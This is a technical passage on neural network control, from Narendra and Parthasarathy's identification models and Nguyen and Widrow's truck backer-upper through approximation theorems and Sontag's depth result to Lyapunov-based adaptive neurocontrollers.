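Model III: y(k+1) = f(Y(k)) + g(U(k))

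Model IV: y(k+1) = f(Y(k), U(k))

The α's and β's are constants, and f and g are nonlinear functions that the networks must learn. Model IV includes the other three but is the hardest to analyze. Model II is particularly suitable for control because the newest input appears only in the term β0u(k), so one can solve the equation for u(k).

To identify a plant, the trainer applies inputs, usually random ones, and trains a model of the same form to predict each next output. The model also needs past outputs to work from. A parallel model takes these from its own earlier predictions, and a series-parallel model takes them from measurements on the plant. The choice affects how backpropagation has to work. One of Narendra and Parthasarathy's plants is y(k+1) = 0.8y(k) + f(u(k)), where a network N has to learn f. With ŷ for the prediction, the parallel model is ŷ(k+1) = 0.8ŷ(k) + N(u(k)), and the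 derivative for a weight w is

∂ŷ(k+1)/∂w = 0.8 ∂ŷ(k)/∂w + ∂N(u(k))/∂w

The first term on the right appears because the weight also affected the previous prediction. Dynamic backpropagation tracks this effect by running the equation forward along with the model. In a series-parallel model, the measured output y(k) replaces ŷ(k). The measured output doesn't depend on the model's weights, so the first term is zero and ordinary (static) backpropagation is enough.

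The series-parallel model is also safer. If the plant's outputs stay within bounds, so do the inputs to the network. A parallel model has its own feedback loop, which may be unstable. After two decades of research, researchers still did not know when such a model converges, even for linear plants. Narendra and Parthasarathy therefore used series-parallel models in nearly all their simulations.

One simulation runs all the way from identification to control. The plant is an example of Model III:

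y(k+1) = y(k)/(1 + y(k)²) + u(k)³

One network learned an estimate f̂ of the first term and another an estimate ĝ of the second. Each had two hidden layers, of 20 and 10 units, which comes to 261 weights per network including the biases. They trained for 100,000 steps on random inputs between −2 and 2. A third network then took 25,000 steps to learn the inverse of ĝ, that is, to find the input for which ĝ gives a required value between −4 and 4. Here the inverse causes no ambiguity, because no two numbers have the same cube. The controller combined the networks in the formula

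u(k) = ĝ⁻¹(0.6y(k) + r(k) − f̂(y(k)))

If all three networks were exact, the two f terms would cancel and the closed loop would follow the reference model's equation, y(k+1) = 0.6y(k) + r(k). The difference e between the plant's output and the reference model's would obey e(k+1) = 0.6e(k), shrinking by 40% at every step. The networks were only approximations, but when r was the sum of two sine waves, the two outputs were almost indistinguishable.

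Several of the other simulations failed, at least at first. In one, the model's output followed the plant's closely while its weights were still changing, but diverged from it when training stopped after 500 steps. The continual corrections had hidden how little the model had learned. Narendra and Parthasarathy continued training for 50,000 steps with random inputs, after which the model followed the plant without further training. In another simulation, identification and control started together. This worked when the model and controller were both adjusted at every step, but when they were adjusted only every ten steps, the plant's output grew without bound. The same plant had given bounded outputs for bounded inputs on its own, so the feedback caused the instability.

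Another failure was harder to notice. With a plant whose next output depends on u(k) + 1.1u(k−1), the output followed its reference while the inputs grew without limit. In the sequence 1, −1.1, 1.21, −1.331 and so on, each input cancels the effect of the one before it, so a designer who watches only the output won't notice the growth until the actuator reaches its limit.

Narendra and Parthasarathy excluded such plants by assumption, and they explicitly stated several other assumptions. The plant's output must stay bounded for the inputs in use, its state must be recoverable from past inputs and outputs, and each input must affect the next output. If the control formula contains an inverse, that inverse must exist and a network must be able to approximate it. Some setting of the controller's weights must also make the controlled plant match the reference model. They knew of few methods for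 checking these assumptions for nonlinear plants in general. Requiring bounded outputs alone rules out many of the plants that most need a controller, and they named unstable plants as an obvious next step.

### Teaching a truck to back up

In Narendra and Parthasarathy's simulations, every step has a target, but Nguyen and Widrow's truck has one only for the end of the run, when the trailer should be square to the dock and in line with it. The right early moves may even take the truck farther from that goal, because they position it for later moves.

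Nguyen and Widrow first trained a forward model of the truck, which they called an emulator. Its five inputs were the four state variables and the steering signal, and its four outputs predicted the next state. It had a hidden layer of 25 units, a number they found by experiment because no theory determined it. To train the emulator, they backed up the simulated truck with random steering signals and used backpropagation to adjust the emulator to predict each next state.

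The controller, also with 25 hidden units, started with random weights. In each run, the truck began at a random position and backed up in small steps until it hit something. If that took K steps, the run produced the states x(0) to x(K) and the steering signals u(0) to u(K−1). The error to minimize, averaged over the runs, was

J = α1(xdock − xtrailer)² + α2(ydock − ytrailer)² + α3θtrailer²

where xtrailer, ytrailer and θtrailer are the final coordinates and angle of the trailer, and the constants α1 to α3 set the importance of each part. The final angle of the cab did not count.

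Training then worked backwards through the run. Let E be the emulator, N the controller and λ(k) the derivative of J with respect to the state at step k. For a state that consists of a single number, the chain rule gives

∂J/∂u(k) = λ(k+1) ∂E/∂u

λ(k) = λ(k+1) ∂E/∂x + (∂J/∂u(k)) ∂N/∂x

with all the derivatives of E and N taken at step k. The first equation converts an error in a state into an error in the steering signal that led to it. The second passes the error back to the previous state, which affects the next one both through the truck's motion and through the controller's response to it. For a state of four numbers the products become matrix products. Each steering error yields a change in the controller's weights, and the total change is the sum over all K steps, though Nguyen and Widrow applied each change immediately for simplicity.

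The one-number plant used earlier, x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k), is enough to illustrate this. The controller is u = −wx with w = 0.5. A two-step run starts at x(0) = 1 and the target is zero, so J = x(2)². The states are 1, 0.7 and 0.49.

- At the end, λ(2) = 2 × 0.49 = 0.98. The plant adds the command to the state unchanged, so ∂J/∂u(1) is also 0.98. Since u(1) = −0.7w, this step contributes −0.7 × 0.98 = −0.686 to ∂J/∂w.
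- One step earlier, λ(1) = 0.98 × 1.2 − 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.686, and ∂J/∂u(0) is the same. Since u(0) = −w, this step contributes another −0.686.

The sum is −1.372. A gradient step with η = 0.1 therefore raises w from 0.5 to about 0.64, and J falls from 0.24 to 0.10.

Nguyen and Widrow needed the emulator because backpropagation cannot pass an error through a real truck. But they used it only to compute derivatives and measured the final error on the simulated truck. Flaws in the emulator could therefore distort the corrections to the controller, but not the measurement of where the trailer had stopped.

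The training had 16 lessons of increasing difficulty. In the easiest, the trailer started half a truck length from the dock and pointed at it, with the cab at a random angle of up to 30 degrees to either side. In the hardest, the trailer started between one and two truck lengths away and up to one length to either side, and the cab and trailer were set at the same random angle of up to 90 degrees. The early lessons took about 1,000 simulated backups each and the last few about 2,000. The full training took about 20,000 backups and several hours on a workstation.

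Near the end of the last lesson, the root-mean-square error was about 3% of a truck length in the trailer's sideways position and about 7 degrees in its angle. The distance to the dock had no error because the run stopped when the trailer reached it. These figures are averages, so they don't bound the error of a single run.

Nguyen and Widrow could change how the truck drove by changing J. They added a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared steering signals, which requires only an extra term in the error for each signal. The truck then made fewer sharp turns but stopped slightly less accurately.

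They compared a whole run to a single deep network. Counting output layers, the controller and the emulator have two layers each, so signals pass through four layers per step, or 200 layers in a run of 50 steps. This depth exists only while the loop runs or trains. All copies of the controller share the same weights, and the controller that steers the truck still has one hidden layer. A verifier that follows the closed loop for many steps has to deal with the same repetition.

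An error that passes back through so many layers can shrink or grow. In the two-step example, each step back multiplies the error by 0.7, which would leave less than a thousandth of it after 20 steps. A factor of 1.3 would make it 190 times as large over the same 20 steps. The early lessons kept K small by starting near the dock, which may have helped training as much as the easier steering did.

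### Simpler solutions to the same problem

Jenkins and Yuhas (1993), in *A simplified neural network solution through problem decomposition*, showed that a network with two hidden units could back up the truck as well as the 25-hidden-unit network that Nguyen and Widrow had trained from scratch. They divided the task into subtasks and wired control laws for them into the network by hand. This took human design effort, which Nguyen and Widrow's method was meant to save. The size of the trained network and its 20,000 practice runs therefore mostly reflect starting with random weights and no knowledge of the task, rather than how hard the truck is to control.

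Kong and Kosko compared a fuzzy controller with a neural one in *Adaptive Fuzzy Systems for Backing up a Truck-and-Trailer* (1992). A fuzzy controller works from rules in everyday terms. One rule keeps the wheel roughly straight if the truck is near the center line and points the right way. The terms have gradual boundaries, so a steering angle of 20 degrees has a membership of 0.5 in "positive medium" and 0.3 in "positive big". The controller weights each rule's output by how well the current state fits the rule's conditions, then steers by the center of the combined result. For a truck without a trailer, 35 common-sense rules covered five ranges of position and seven of angle, and the truck backed up smoothly. A neural controller with 24 hidden units took more than 100,000 training iterations and sometimes steered the truck along an irregular path.

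This is weak evidence against Nguyen and Widrow's method, because Kong and Kosko did not use it. They used simple equations of motion instead of a trained emulator, reporting that backpropagation failed to converge for some sets of training samples. They took the network's target steering angles from the fuzzy controller's trajectories, so the network learned from 35 examples to imitate the controller it was compared with. Their robustness test has a similar flaw, since they removed rules from the finished fuzzy controller but examples from the network's training set. The fuzzy controller performed well until it had lost more than half of its rules.

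The fuzzy controller had the advantage that an engineer could read and repair it. Both controllers performed badly when the truck started on the center line pointing exactly the wrong way. In the fuzzy controller, the rules' outputs canceled out at that position, and adding one rule fixed the problem. A network has no single weight that an engineer could change to the same effect. Kong and Kosko also translated their network into a table of fuzzy rules by averaging its output over each combination of position and angle. The table had no rule for holding the truck steady at the goal. Over 100 trials, the table's average docking error, which combined position and angle, was 6.7, compared with 1.4 for a table that a clustering method had derived from the fuzzy controller's data.

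Adding the trailer tripled the number of fuzzy rules to 105. The neural controller kept its 24 hidden units, but some of its training runs didn't converge. The controller from the run that converged performed well in all but a few cases. In *Neurocontrol and Fuzzy Logic*, Werbos considered the two techniques complementary. Networks extract information from the plant, while fuzzy rules mainly record what experts can put into words, so a designer could start with rules and tune them by learning.

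The kind of learning that had balanced the pole also worked on the truck. In *An application of the temporal difference algorithm to the truck backer-upper problem* (2014), Gatti and Embrechts trained a network to estimate the value of the truck's states. Their simple implementation backed the truck into the dock from random positions.

### A collection from 1990

Researchers from most of these lines of work contributed to *Neural Networks for Control*, which Miller, Sutton and Werbos (1990) edited. The book grew out of an October 1988 workshop at the University of New Hampshire and covered general principles, robot motion and applications. Barto wrote an overview of learning for control, and Narendra wrote a chapter on adaptive control. Other contributors included Nguyen and Widrow, Anderson, and Mitsuo Kawato, who studied the control of arm movements. L. Gordon Kraft and David Campagna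 compared a type of network called CMAC with traditional adaptive controllers.

Miller and colleagues included an appendix describing seven benchmark control problems, which the field needed. Psaltis and colleagues had tested their methods on a coordinate conversion, Narendra and Parthasarathy on equations of their own, and Nguyen and Widrow on a truck, so nobody could tell from the published results which method worked best.

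## Is one hidden layer enough for control?

Most of the controllers described so far had one or two hidden layers, and no theory determined how many layers or units a task required. In 1989 several researchers proved that one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. This left the question of depth open for control, because some plants need a controller that isn't continuous.

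### What the theorems of 1989 guarantee

Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, considered networks with one hidden layer and a linear output:

G(x) = α1σ(w1·x + b1) + … + αnσ(wn·x + bn)

Here x is the vector of inputs, each between 0 and 1, and wj·x is the weighted sum that hidden unit j computes. The activation function σ can be any continuous function that tends to 1 as its argument goes to +∞ and to 0 as it goes to −∞. Cybenko proved that for every continuous function f of these inputs and every ε > 0, some network of this form satisfies |G(x) − f(x)| < ε at every x.

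The reason is easy to see with one input. A unit with a very large weight is almost a step. Suppose we divide the range from 0 to 1 into 100 intervals and place a step at each boundary, whose height is the change in f over one interval. The network is then a staircase that follows f. If f never changes faster than x does, the error is at most about 0.01.

With several inputs, a unit's step runs along a whole line or plane, so this construction no longer works. Cybenko instead argued by contradiction. If the networks couldn't get close to some continuous function, then by a standard theorem there would be a nonzero weighting of the input points, positive in some places and negative in others, under which every possible unit sums to zero. As the units get steeper, they approach steps, so the weighting would also have to sum to zero over the part of the cube on either side of any flat cut. Only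 a weighting that is zero everywhere has this property, which is a contradiction. The argument proves that a suitable network exists without constructing it.

Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, allowed any activation function that rises from 0 to 1 without decreasing, even one that jumps. They proved that, for any number of inputs, a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function to within ε everywhere on a closed and bounded set. It can also approximate practically any discontinuous function, except on a set of inputs whose probability can be as small as one likes, under any probability distribution chosen beforehand. Ken-ichi Funahashi had published closely related theorems for continuous activation functions the same year, and Hornik and colleagues acknowledged them in a note added in proof.

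Later work extended the result to almost every activation function. Hutter explains in *Introduction to Neural Network Approximation Theory* that one hidden layer with a continuous activation function is universal if and only if the function is not a polynomial. Polynomials fail because adding units doesn't raise the degree of the output. A sum of polynomials of degree 3, for instance, never has a degree above 3. ReLU isn't a polynomial, so the theorem covers it.

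### What the theorems leave out

Cybenko's theorem sets no limit on the number of units or the size of the weights. Hornik and colleagues did not address how many units a given accuracy requires, and they left for later work how that number grows with the number of inputs. The theorems also do not provide a way to find the weights. Hornik and colleagues nevertheless concluded that if a network fails in an application, the cause must be inadequate learning, too few hidden units, or the lack of a deterministic relationship between inputs and targets.

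The guarantee also holds only inside the bounded set, which matters when the plant's state can leave it. For example, the unstable plant from the first section follows x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k). The output of a network of S-shaped units cannot exceed some limit M in magnitude. If the state is above 5M, the plant adds more than M to it at each step and the network can subtract at most M, so the state grows forever. More units or larger weights can raise M, but it is finite for any particular network.

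Inside the set, small errors have little effect on this plant. If a network approximates the law u = −x to within 0.01, the closed loop is x(k+1) = 0.2x(k) + e(k), where the error e(k) is at most 0.01 in size. The state then settles within 0.0125 of zero, though it may never reach zero.

The exceptional set, the states that the network misclassifies, is a bigger problem. Bang-bang controllers, such as the early pole balancers, sort states into two classes. Cybenko showed that a network with one hidden layer can make the total volume of misclassified states arbitrarily small, but he added that this result doesn't guarantee where those states are. Their location may not matter much in ordinary pattern recognition, but in a closed loop, a thin ring of wrong commands around the goal can keep every trajectory that starts outside the ring from reaching the goal.

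### Plants that need a second hidden layer

Eduardo Sontag, a mathematician at Rutgers University, turned this concern into a theorem. He first presented it in 1991, in *Feedback Stabilization Using Two-Hidden-Layer Nets*, and the journal version followed in 1992. Sontag (1991), in *Analysis and Regulation of Nonlinear Systems*, states it for plants x(k+1) = P(x(k), u(k)) that meet the following conditions:

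- P is smooth and P(0, 0) = 0, so the plant stays at the origin if the command is zero.
- Some linear law u = Fx makes the origin asymptotically stable for states that start close enough to it.
- From every starting state, some infinite sequence of commands brings the state to the origin in the limit.

No controller of any kind could stabilize the plant without the last condition. The networks consist of threshold units, which output 0 or 1, and may also have direct connections from the inputs to the output. Sontag proved that for every such plant and every closed and bounded set of starting states, some network with two hidden layers brings all those states to the origin. But for some of these plants and sets, no network with one hidden layer can do so, however many units it has.

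A small invented plant shows how one hidden layer can fail. Its state is a point in the plane, and its command u is an angle. Angles that differ by a full turn are the same command, so 350 degrees is equivalent to −10 degrees. Let θ be the direction of the state from the origin. If u is less than 90 degrees away from θ, the plant moves the state straight towards the origin. This move halves the distance when u matches θ exactly, and it gets smaller as the angle between them grows. If u is 90 degrees or more away from θ, the state stays where it is, except very close to the origin, where the distance shrinks whatever the command.

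The controller therefore has to recover an angle from two coordinates. This is an inverse problem, like the conversion from Cartesian to polar coordinates on which Psaltis, Sideris and Yamamura tested their networks. A continuous controller can't solve it for all states. Suppose we move the state once around the origin in a circle. The angle θ grows by 360 degrees, but u must return to its initial value because the state is back where it started. The difference u − θ therefore falls by 360 degrees without a jump, so at some point the command points in exactly the wrong direction, and a state that starts there never moves.

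Threshold units can jump, but in a single hidden layer they jump in too many places. Each unit switches along an entire straight line, and it changes the output by the same amount everywhere on that line. Let A be 1 if the first coordinate is zero or more, and 0 otherwise. Let B do the same for the second coordinate. The two units divide the plane into quadrants, and a good command for each quadrant is the direction of its middle: 45, 135, 225 or 315 degrees. The formula

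u = 225 + 90A − 90B

gives 225 degrees at the lower left, 315 at the lower right and 135 at the upper left, all of which are correct. At the upper right it gives 225 degrees, exactly opposite to the correct 45.

Adding more units to the same layer doesn't help. Suppose a network with one hidden layer kept u within 90 degrees of θ all the way around a circle. Each of its jumps would be within 180 degrees of a whole number of full turns. We could subtract those full turns along each line without changing any command, leaving only jumps of less than 180 degrees. These jumps can't make u fall a full turn behind θ, so u would end the circle 360 degrees higher than it began, which is impossible because the circle starts and ends at the same state.

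A second hidden layer solves the problem with one unit, C, that is 1 only when A and B are both 1. It does this by checking whether A + B − 1.5 is at least zero. The command

u = 225 + 90A − 90B + 180C

is now 405 degrees at the upper right, which is the same as 45. It is never more than 45 degrees off, so every state converges to the origin. With two more units to carry A and B through the second layer, the network has five hidden units.

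The same idea explains why two hidden layers are enough in general. Each state's label is the smallest number of steps that commands need to bring it close to the origin, where the linear law takes over. Because P is continuous, a command that lowers the label of one state also lowers it for all states close enough to it. A bounded set can therefore be covered by a finite number of small cells, each with its own fixed correction to the linear law. The first hidden layer draws the boundaries of the cells, the second detects which cell the state is in, and the output adds that cell's correction.

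Sontag and Sussmann (1997), in *Mathematical Theory of Neural Networks*, say the gap arises because control problems are essentially inverse problems, in which the controller has to find a trajectory that ends in the right place. They distinguish plants that a continuous controller can stabilize, plants that need a controller with jumps but only one hidden layer of threshold units, and plants that need two hidden layers. The invented plant would be in the second group if it tolerated errors of up to 100 degrees, because the single-unit controller u = −90 + 180B is never more than 90 degrees off.

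### How far the result reaches

Sontag said he aimed to explore what different networks can and cannot do, not to provide a practical technique. His theorem doesn't specify how many units are needed or how to train them, and ordinary gradient descent can't train threshold units.

It also doesn't show that today's deep networks can control plants that shallow ones can't. Sontag noted that one hidden layer still fails if its units are tanh instead of thresholds. Any feedforward network of tanh or ReLU units is continuous, so even 100 such layers would leave some states of the plant above stuck. A steep enough network can confine the stuck states to a very narrow wedge. Random tests would then probably miss them, but it would still be impossible to prove that the controller works from every state.

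Many plants don't need a control law with jumps. According to Sontag, one hidden layer is enough for linear plants. Sontag and Sussmann suggest that experiments with one hidden layer had succeeded because almost all of them used feedback linearizable plants, where a suitable command cancels the nonlinear terms and leaves a linear system. In Narendra and Parthasarathy's simulation, for example, the controller subtracted its estimate of f. A continuous controller can stabilize these plants, so Sontag's obstacle doesn't arise. It can arise on other plants, so for control, Hornik and colleagues' list of possible causes of failure should also include the possibility that the best law may have a jump that the network can't put in the right place.

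### How depth saves units

Even when one hidden layer is enough in principle, a deep network may need far fewer units. The comparison is easiest for ReLU networks because their output is piecewise linear, so its pieces can be counted. With one input, the graph consists of straight pieces that meet at kinks. Each unit in a single hidden layer adds at most one kink, so n units give at most n + 1 pieces.

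Now take the function

T(x) = 2ReLU(x) − 4ReLU(x − 1/2)

for x between 0 and 1. It uses two units. Its graph is a tent that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1/2, then falls back to 0. If we apply T again to the result, the second T receives every value from 0 to 1 on the way up and again on the way down. It draws a complete tent each time, so T(T(x)) has two tents and four pieces. Every further application doubles the number. Applied k times, T has 2^k pieces and needs k hidden layers of two units each.

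For k = 10, the deep network has 20 units and 61 weights and biases, and its graph has 1,024 pieces. A network with one hidden layer needs at least 1,023 units and at least 3,070 weights and biases to compute the same function.

Guido Montúfar and colleagues proved a general version in 2014. With several inputs, the pieces are regions of the input space, and the network is linear in each. Let d be the number of inputs, L the number of hidden layers and n the number of units in each, with n at least d. If C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j things from n, the largest number of regions that such a network can have is at least

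⌊n/d⌋^(d(L−1)) × (C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d))

where ⌊n/d⌋ is n/d rounded down. The factor in parentheses is the maximum for a single hidden layer. Each earlier layer can fold the input space onto itself, as the tent does, so the later layers draw the same pattern in every fold.

With two inputs and three hidden layers of ten units, the formula gives 5⁴ × 56 = 35,000 regions. One hidden layer of 30 units has at most 466. A fairer comparison gives both networks the same number of weights and biases, because connections between hidden layers also take up memory. The deep network has 261, which is enough for one hidden layer of 65 units, and that layer has at most 2,146 regions.

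These figures are for the best possible weights, and trained networks rarely come close to them. In 2019 Boris Hanin and David Rolnick proved that in networks with random initial weights, the average number of pieces along a line through the input space grows only in proportion to the total number of units, whether the network is deep or shallow. In their experiments, the number also stayed far below the exponential maximum after training.

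Depth makes many pieces possible, and therefore many cases for a verifier, but the weights determine how many pieces a network has. For example, if we multiply the tent T by 0.45, its peak is 0.45 instead of 1. The next layer has its kink at 1/2, which its input never reaches, so it adds no pieces. Ten such layers still have 20 units but only two pieces.

### Predictive control as a piecewise linear function

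The widely used model predictive controller is itself piecewise linear. At each step, a computer uses a model of the plant to find the best sequence of commands over a fixed number of future steps (the horizon), within given limits on states and commands. It applies only the first command, then repeats the calculation.

Suppose the plant is again x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k), the command must be between −1 and 1, and the controller looks one step ahead to make the next state as close to zero as possible. The best command is −1.2x if the limits allow it, and otherwise −1 or 1. This law has three pieces, and two ReLU units reproduce it exactly:

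u = ReLU(1 − 1.2x) − ReLU(−1 − 1.2x) − 1

The same holds for larger linear plants with linear limits and a quadratic cost. Once we know which limits restrict the solution, we can find the best command by solving linear equations, so each combination of these limits gives one linear piece. An engineer can compute all the pieces in advance and store them in a table instead of solving the problem while the plant is running. But the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the horizon and the number of limits.

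One hidden layer can't always represent such a law exactly, for much the same reason it failed on the invented plant. The slope of a first-layer ReLU unit changes by the same amount along an entire line, whereas the boundary between two pieces of a control law often ends where it meets a third piece. For example, the function max(0, x1, x2) has three boundaries that start at the origin and run in different directions. No single hidden layer can reproduce it, but two can. The first computes max(x1, x2) as ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2), and the second replaces negative results with zero.

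Benjamin Karg and Sergio Lucia proved in 2020 that deep ReLU networks can represent any predictive control law of this kind exactly. They write each command as the difference between two convex functions, whose graphs curve only upwards. A convex piecewise linear function is the maximum of its linear pieces, and a network can compute a maximum one piece at a time, because max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b). Each hidden layer compares the largest value so far with the next piece. It needs one unit for the comparison and one for each state variable it passes on.

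This construction uses as many layers as the convex function has pieces, so it isn't compact. Karg and Lucia argue for compactness from the region count instead, but that count shows only that a small deep network can have a great many pieces. Those pieces share a few hundred weights, so they can't match an arbitrary table with thousands of unrelated entries. Karg and Lucia considered approximation more promising than exact representation.

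They trained networks to imitate the exact law on two simulated plants, each with four state variables. One plant consisted of two masses connected by springs to each other and to walls on either side. The exact law took up 692 kilobytes. A network with six hidden layers of six units needed 1.9 kilobytes, and over 10,000 runs it took 1.5% longer on average than the exact law to bring the masses to rest. A network with one hidden layer of 43 units, which used slightly more memory, took 12.5% longer.

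The difference was smaller on the other plant, a pendulum on a cart. Six hidden layers of ten units took 3.8% longer than the exact law, and one hidden layer of 120 units took 6% longer. Both laws were continuous, so a wide enough single layer could have come as close as the deep networks did. Depth helped in these tests by giving a better approximation for the same amount of memory.

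## What could be proved about the early controllers?

The approximation theorems guarantee that a good network exists, but an engineer needs to know whether a particular controller will keep its plant under control. In 1990 nobody could prove this. Nguyen and Widrow left the proof to future research, and Narendra and Parthasarathy wrote that rigorous solutions would need considerable progress in nonlinear control theory. The truck paper appeared in a special issue whose articles left out complete proofs, as Antsaklis (1990) noted in the editorial, *Neural Networks in Control Systems*. Nine years later, Lewis, Jagannathan and Yeşildirek still found that most papers on neural robot control relied on ad hoc designs and simulations (*Neural Network Control of Robot Manipulators and Nonlinear Systems*, 1999).

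By then, adaptive control had provided some guarantees. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, trace the idea to the "MIT rule" of 1958, which adjusts a controller's parameters by gradient descent on the tracking error. Engineers soon found that this rule can make the loop unstable, especially if the error signal lags behind the adjustment. From the 1960s on, they chose a Lyapunov function first and derived the adjustment rule from it. In the 1990s, several groups used the same method to derive rules for adjusting the weights of a neural network.

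### A guarantee for a network that keeps learning

The simplest case is a plant with one state variable that moves continuously:

x' = f(x) + u

Here x' is the rate of change of x, and f is an unknown function. A network estimates f while the controller is running. Its hidden units φ1(x) to φn(x) are fixed and only its output weights change, so its output is linear in the adjustable weights. Let W be the best possible weights, which nobody knows. Then

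f(x) = W·φ(x) + ε(x)

where ε is the approximation error that remains even with the best weights. Suppose its size is never more than ε̄ in the range of states that matters. Let xd be the desired state, which may change with time, e = x − xd the tracking error, and Ŵ the network's present weights. The controller is

u = −Ŵ·φ(x) − ke + xd'

The first term cancels the estimated f, the second pushes the state back towards the target with gain k, and the third supplies the motion that the target itself requires. If we put this command into the plant's equation and write W̃ = W − Ŵ for the error in the weights, we get

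e' = W̃·φ(x) + ε − ke

The weights follow the law

Ŵ' = Γφ(x)e

where Γ is a positive constant that sets the speed of learning. If the state is above its target, the weights of the active units rise and the controller subtracts more. This is backpropagation for the output layer, in continuous time. It needs no forward model because the command adds directly to x', so the designer already knows how a change in the command affects the plant.

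The Lyapunov function combines the tracking error with the error in the weights:

V = e²/2 + |W̃|²/(2Γ)

Since W is constant, W̃' = −Ŵ', and the rate of change of V is

V' = ee' − W̃·Ŵ'/Γ

= −ke² + eε + eW̃·φ(x) − eW̃·φ(x)

= −ke² + eε

The two terms containing the unknown W̃ cancel, which is the reason for choosing this weight law. The product eε is at most |e|ε̄, so V falls whenever |e| exceeds ε̄/k. If the network can represent f exactly, ε is zero and V never rises. Lewis and colleagues prove that in this ideal case the weights stay bounded and the tracking error goes to zero.

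Most of the stability comes from the term −ke. If the target is constant and we remove the network, the controller is u = −ke. The same calculation with V = e²/2 then shows that the error shrinks whenever its magnitude exceeds F/k, where F is the maximum of |f|. If F is 10 and k is 5, this threshold is 2. Adding a network that approximates f to within 0.1 lowers it to 0.02. The network makes the loop more accurate, but the linear controller already keeps the error bounded without it.

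### Why the weights can drift

When the tracking error is smaller than ε̄/k, V can rise. Since V includes the weights, they can grow without limit while the tracking error stays small.

The plant x' = 0.5 + u, with its constant force of 0.5, shows this. Let the target be zero, so that e = x, and let the network have a single unit, φ(x) = x. This unit can't represent a constant force, so the best weight is zero and ε is 0.5. With k = 1 and Γ = 1, the weight law is Ŵ' = x², so the weight grows whenever x is not zero. The state stays close to 0.5/(1 + Ŵ), which approaches zero but never reaches it. The weight is about 8 after 1,000 seconds and about 90 after a million.

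The tracking error shrinks as the weight grows, so an engineer who watches only the error sees nothing wrong. But the weight acts as extra feedback gain. If a digital controller updates its command every 0.1 seconds, this plant becomes unstable once the total gain, 1 + Ŵ, passes 20, which takes about three hours. Beyond that point, each correction overshoots by more than the error it was meant to remove.

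In *Neural-Net Robot Controller*, Lewis (1995) argued that standard backpropagation can produce unbounded weights in this way when it runs inside a control loop. Researchers in adaptive control had met the same problem in the early 1980s, when they found that their adaptive laws did not withstand disturbances or fast plant dynamics missing from the model. One remedy that Annaswamy and Fradkov describe is to vary the reference signal enough that φ(x) keeps pointing in new directions, a condition called persistent excitation. Any error in the weights then soon shows up as tracking error. But an operator who wants the plant to hold still can't supply such a signal.

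The other remedy is to change the weight law. Gaudio, Gibson and colleagues (2019), in *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning*, compare the common changes with methods that machine learning uses against overfitting:

- The sigma-modification, Ŵ' = Γ(φ(x)e − κŴ), constantly pulls the weights towards zero. It corresponds to the penalty on squared weights in ridge regression.
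- The e-modification, Ŵ' = Γ(φ(x)e − κ|e|Ŵ), pulls less as the tracking error gets smaller.
- A dead zone stops learning while the error is below a threshold, much as early stopping ends the training of a network.
- Projection keeps the weights inside a region chosen in advance, as projected gradient descent does.

With the sigma-modification and κ = 0.01, the weight in the example settles at about 2.3, but the state stays about 0.15 from its target.

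Lewis and colleagues use the e-modification. Suppose the designer knows a number B that is at least as large as |W|. The extra term then gives

V' ≤ −|e|(k|e| + κ|W̃|² − κB|W̃| − ε̄)

The expression in parentheses is positive, so V falls, whenever at least one of these conditions holds:

|e| > (ε̄ + κB²/4)/k

|W̃| > B/2 + √(B²/4 + ε̄/κ)

V can rise only in a bounded region around zero, so the tracking error and the weights both stay bounded. A smaller κ lowers the threshold for the tracking error but raises the one for the weights.

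### Keeping the state in range

The guarantee no longer applies if a disturbance or a bad early command takes the state out of the bounded set on which the network approximates f to within ε̄. Robert Sanner and Jean-Jacques Slotine of MIT published a solution in 1992. Their design, patented as *Stable adaptive neural network controller*, combines two controllers. Inside the normal operating range, the network works as described above. Outside a slightly larger range, a sliding controller takes over and pushes the state back with a force larger than the known upper limit on f. Between the two ranges, the design blends the two commands smoothly, because a sudden switch could cause rapid flipping between the controllers. The sliding controller needs only a rough upper limit on f, so the stability proof holds for every starting state.

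Sanner and Slotine also explain how to choose the hidden units. Each is a bell-shaped Gaussian function centered on a point of a regular grid, and the grid spacing depends on how quickly f can vary. The approximation error has three sources: f may vary faster than assumed, Gaussians are not ideal for reconstructing a function from samples, and the grid is finite. The designer keeps the error from each source below a third of ε̄. This is one of the few designs in which theory determines the number of units.

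The number of units can be very large. In *Stable Adaptive Neurocontrollers for Spacecraft and Space Robots*, Sanner used the method to turn a simulated spacecraft with unknown dynamics. The network's inputs were the spacecraft's three rates of rotation, with 11 grid points for each, so it had 1,331 units. With 21 outputs, it had 27,951 adjustable weights. All the weights started at zero, but the controller soon tracked the desired motion much better than the same controller without a network. Sanner kept the inputs to three by assuming that outside forces depended only on the rates of rotation. Adding the four numbers that describe the spacecraft's orientation, also with 11 grid points each, would have required more than 19 million units.

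### Training the hidden layer too

A network that trains its hidden units can put them where they are useful, so it doesn't have to cover the whole input range with a grid. Andrew Barron proved in 1993 that for a broad class of functions of n inputs, no fixed set of L units can guarantee a squared error below the order of 1/L^(2/n). Lewis and colleagues' network for a two-joint robot arm has ten inputs, five for each joint, so halving this limit on the error would take 32 times as many fixed units. They found that ten units were enough for the arm when the hidden layer was trained.

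The difficulty is that the output is no longer linear in all the weights. If H stands for the weights of the hidden layer, the network's output is W·σ(Hx), and the unknown terms in V' don't cancel exactly. Lewis, Yeşildirek and Kai Liu solved this problem in work they published in 1995 and 1996. They replaced the effect of an error in the hidden weights with its linear approximation:

σ(Hx) − σ(Ĥx) = σ'(Ĥx)(H − Ĥ)x + higher-order terms

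The linear part cancels if the hidden weights are trained by backpropagating the tracking error. The higher-order terms remain and act on the loop like a disturbance. To limit their effect, the controller needs three additions: the e-modification for both layers, a correction to the law for the output weights, and a feedback term that gets stronger as the weights grow. With these, Lewis and colleagues prove that the tracking error and all the weights stay bounded. They can give a guarantee for plain backpropagation only if there are no disturbances, approximation errors or higher-order terms, and they note that the last condition amounts to assuming that f is linear.

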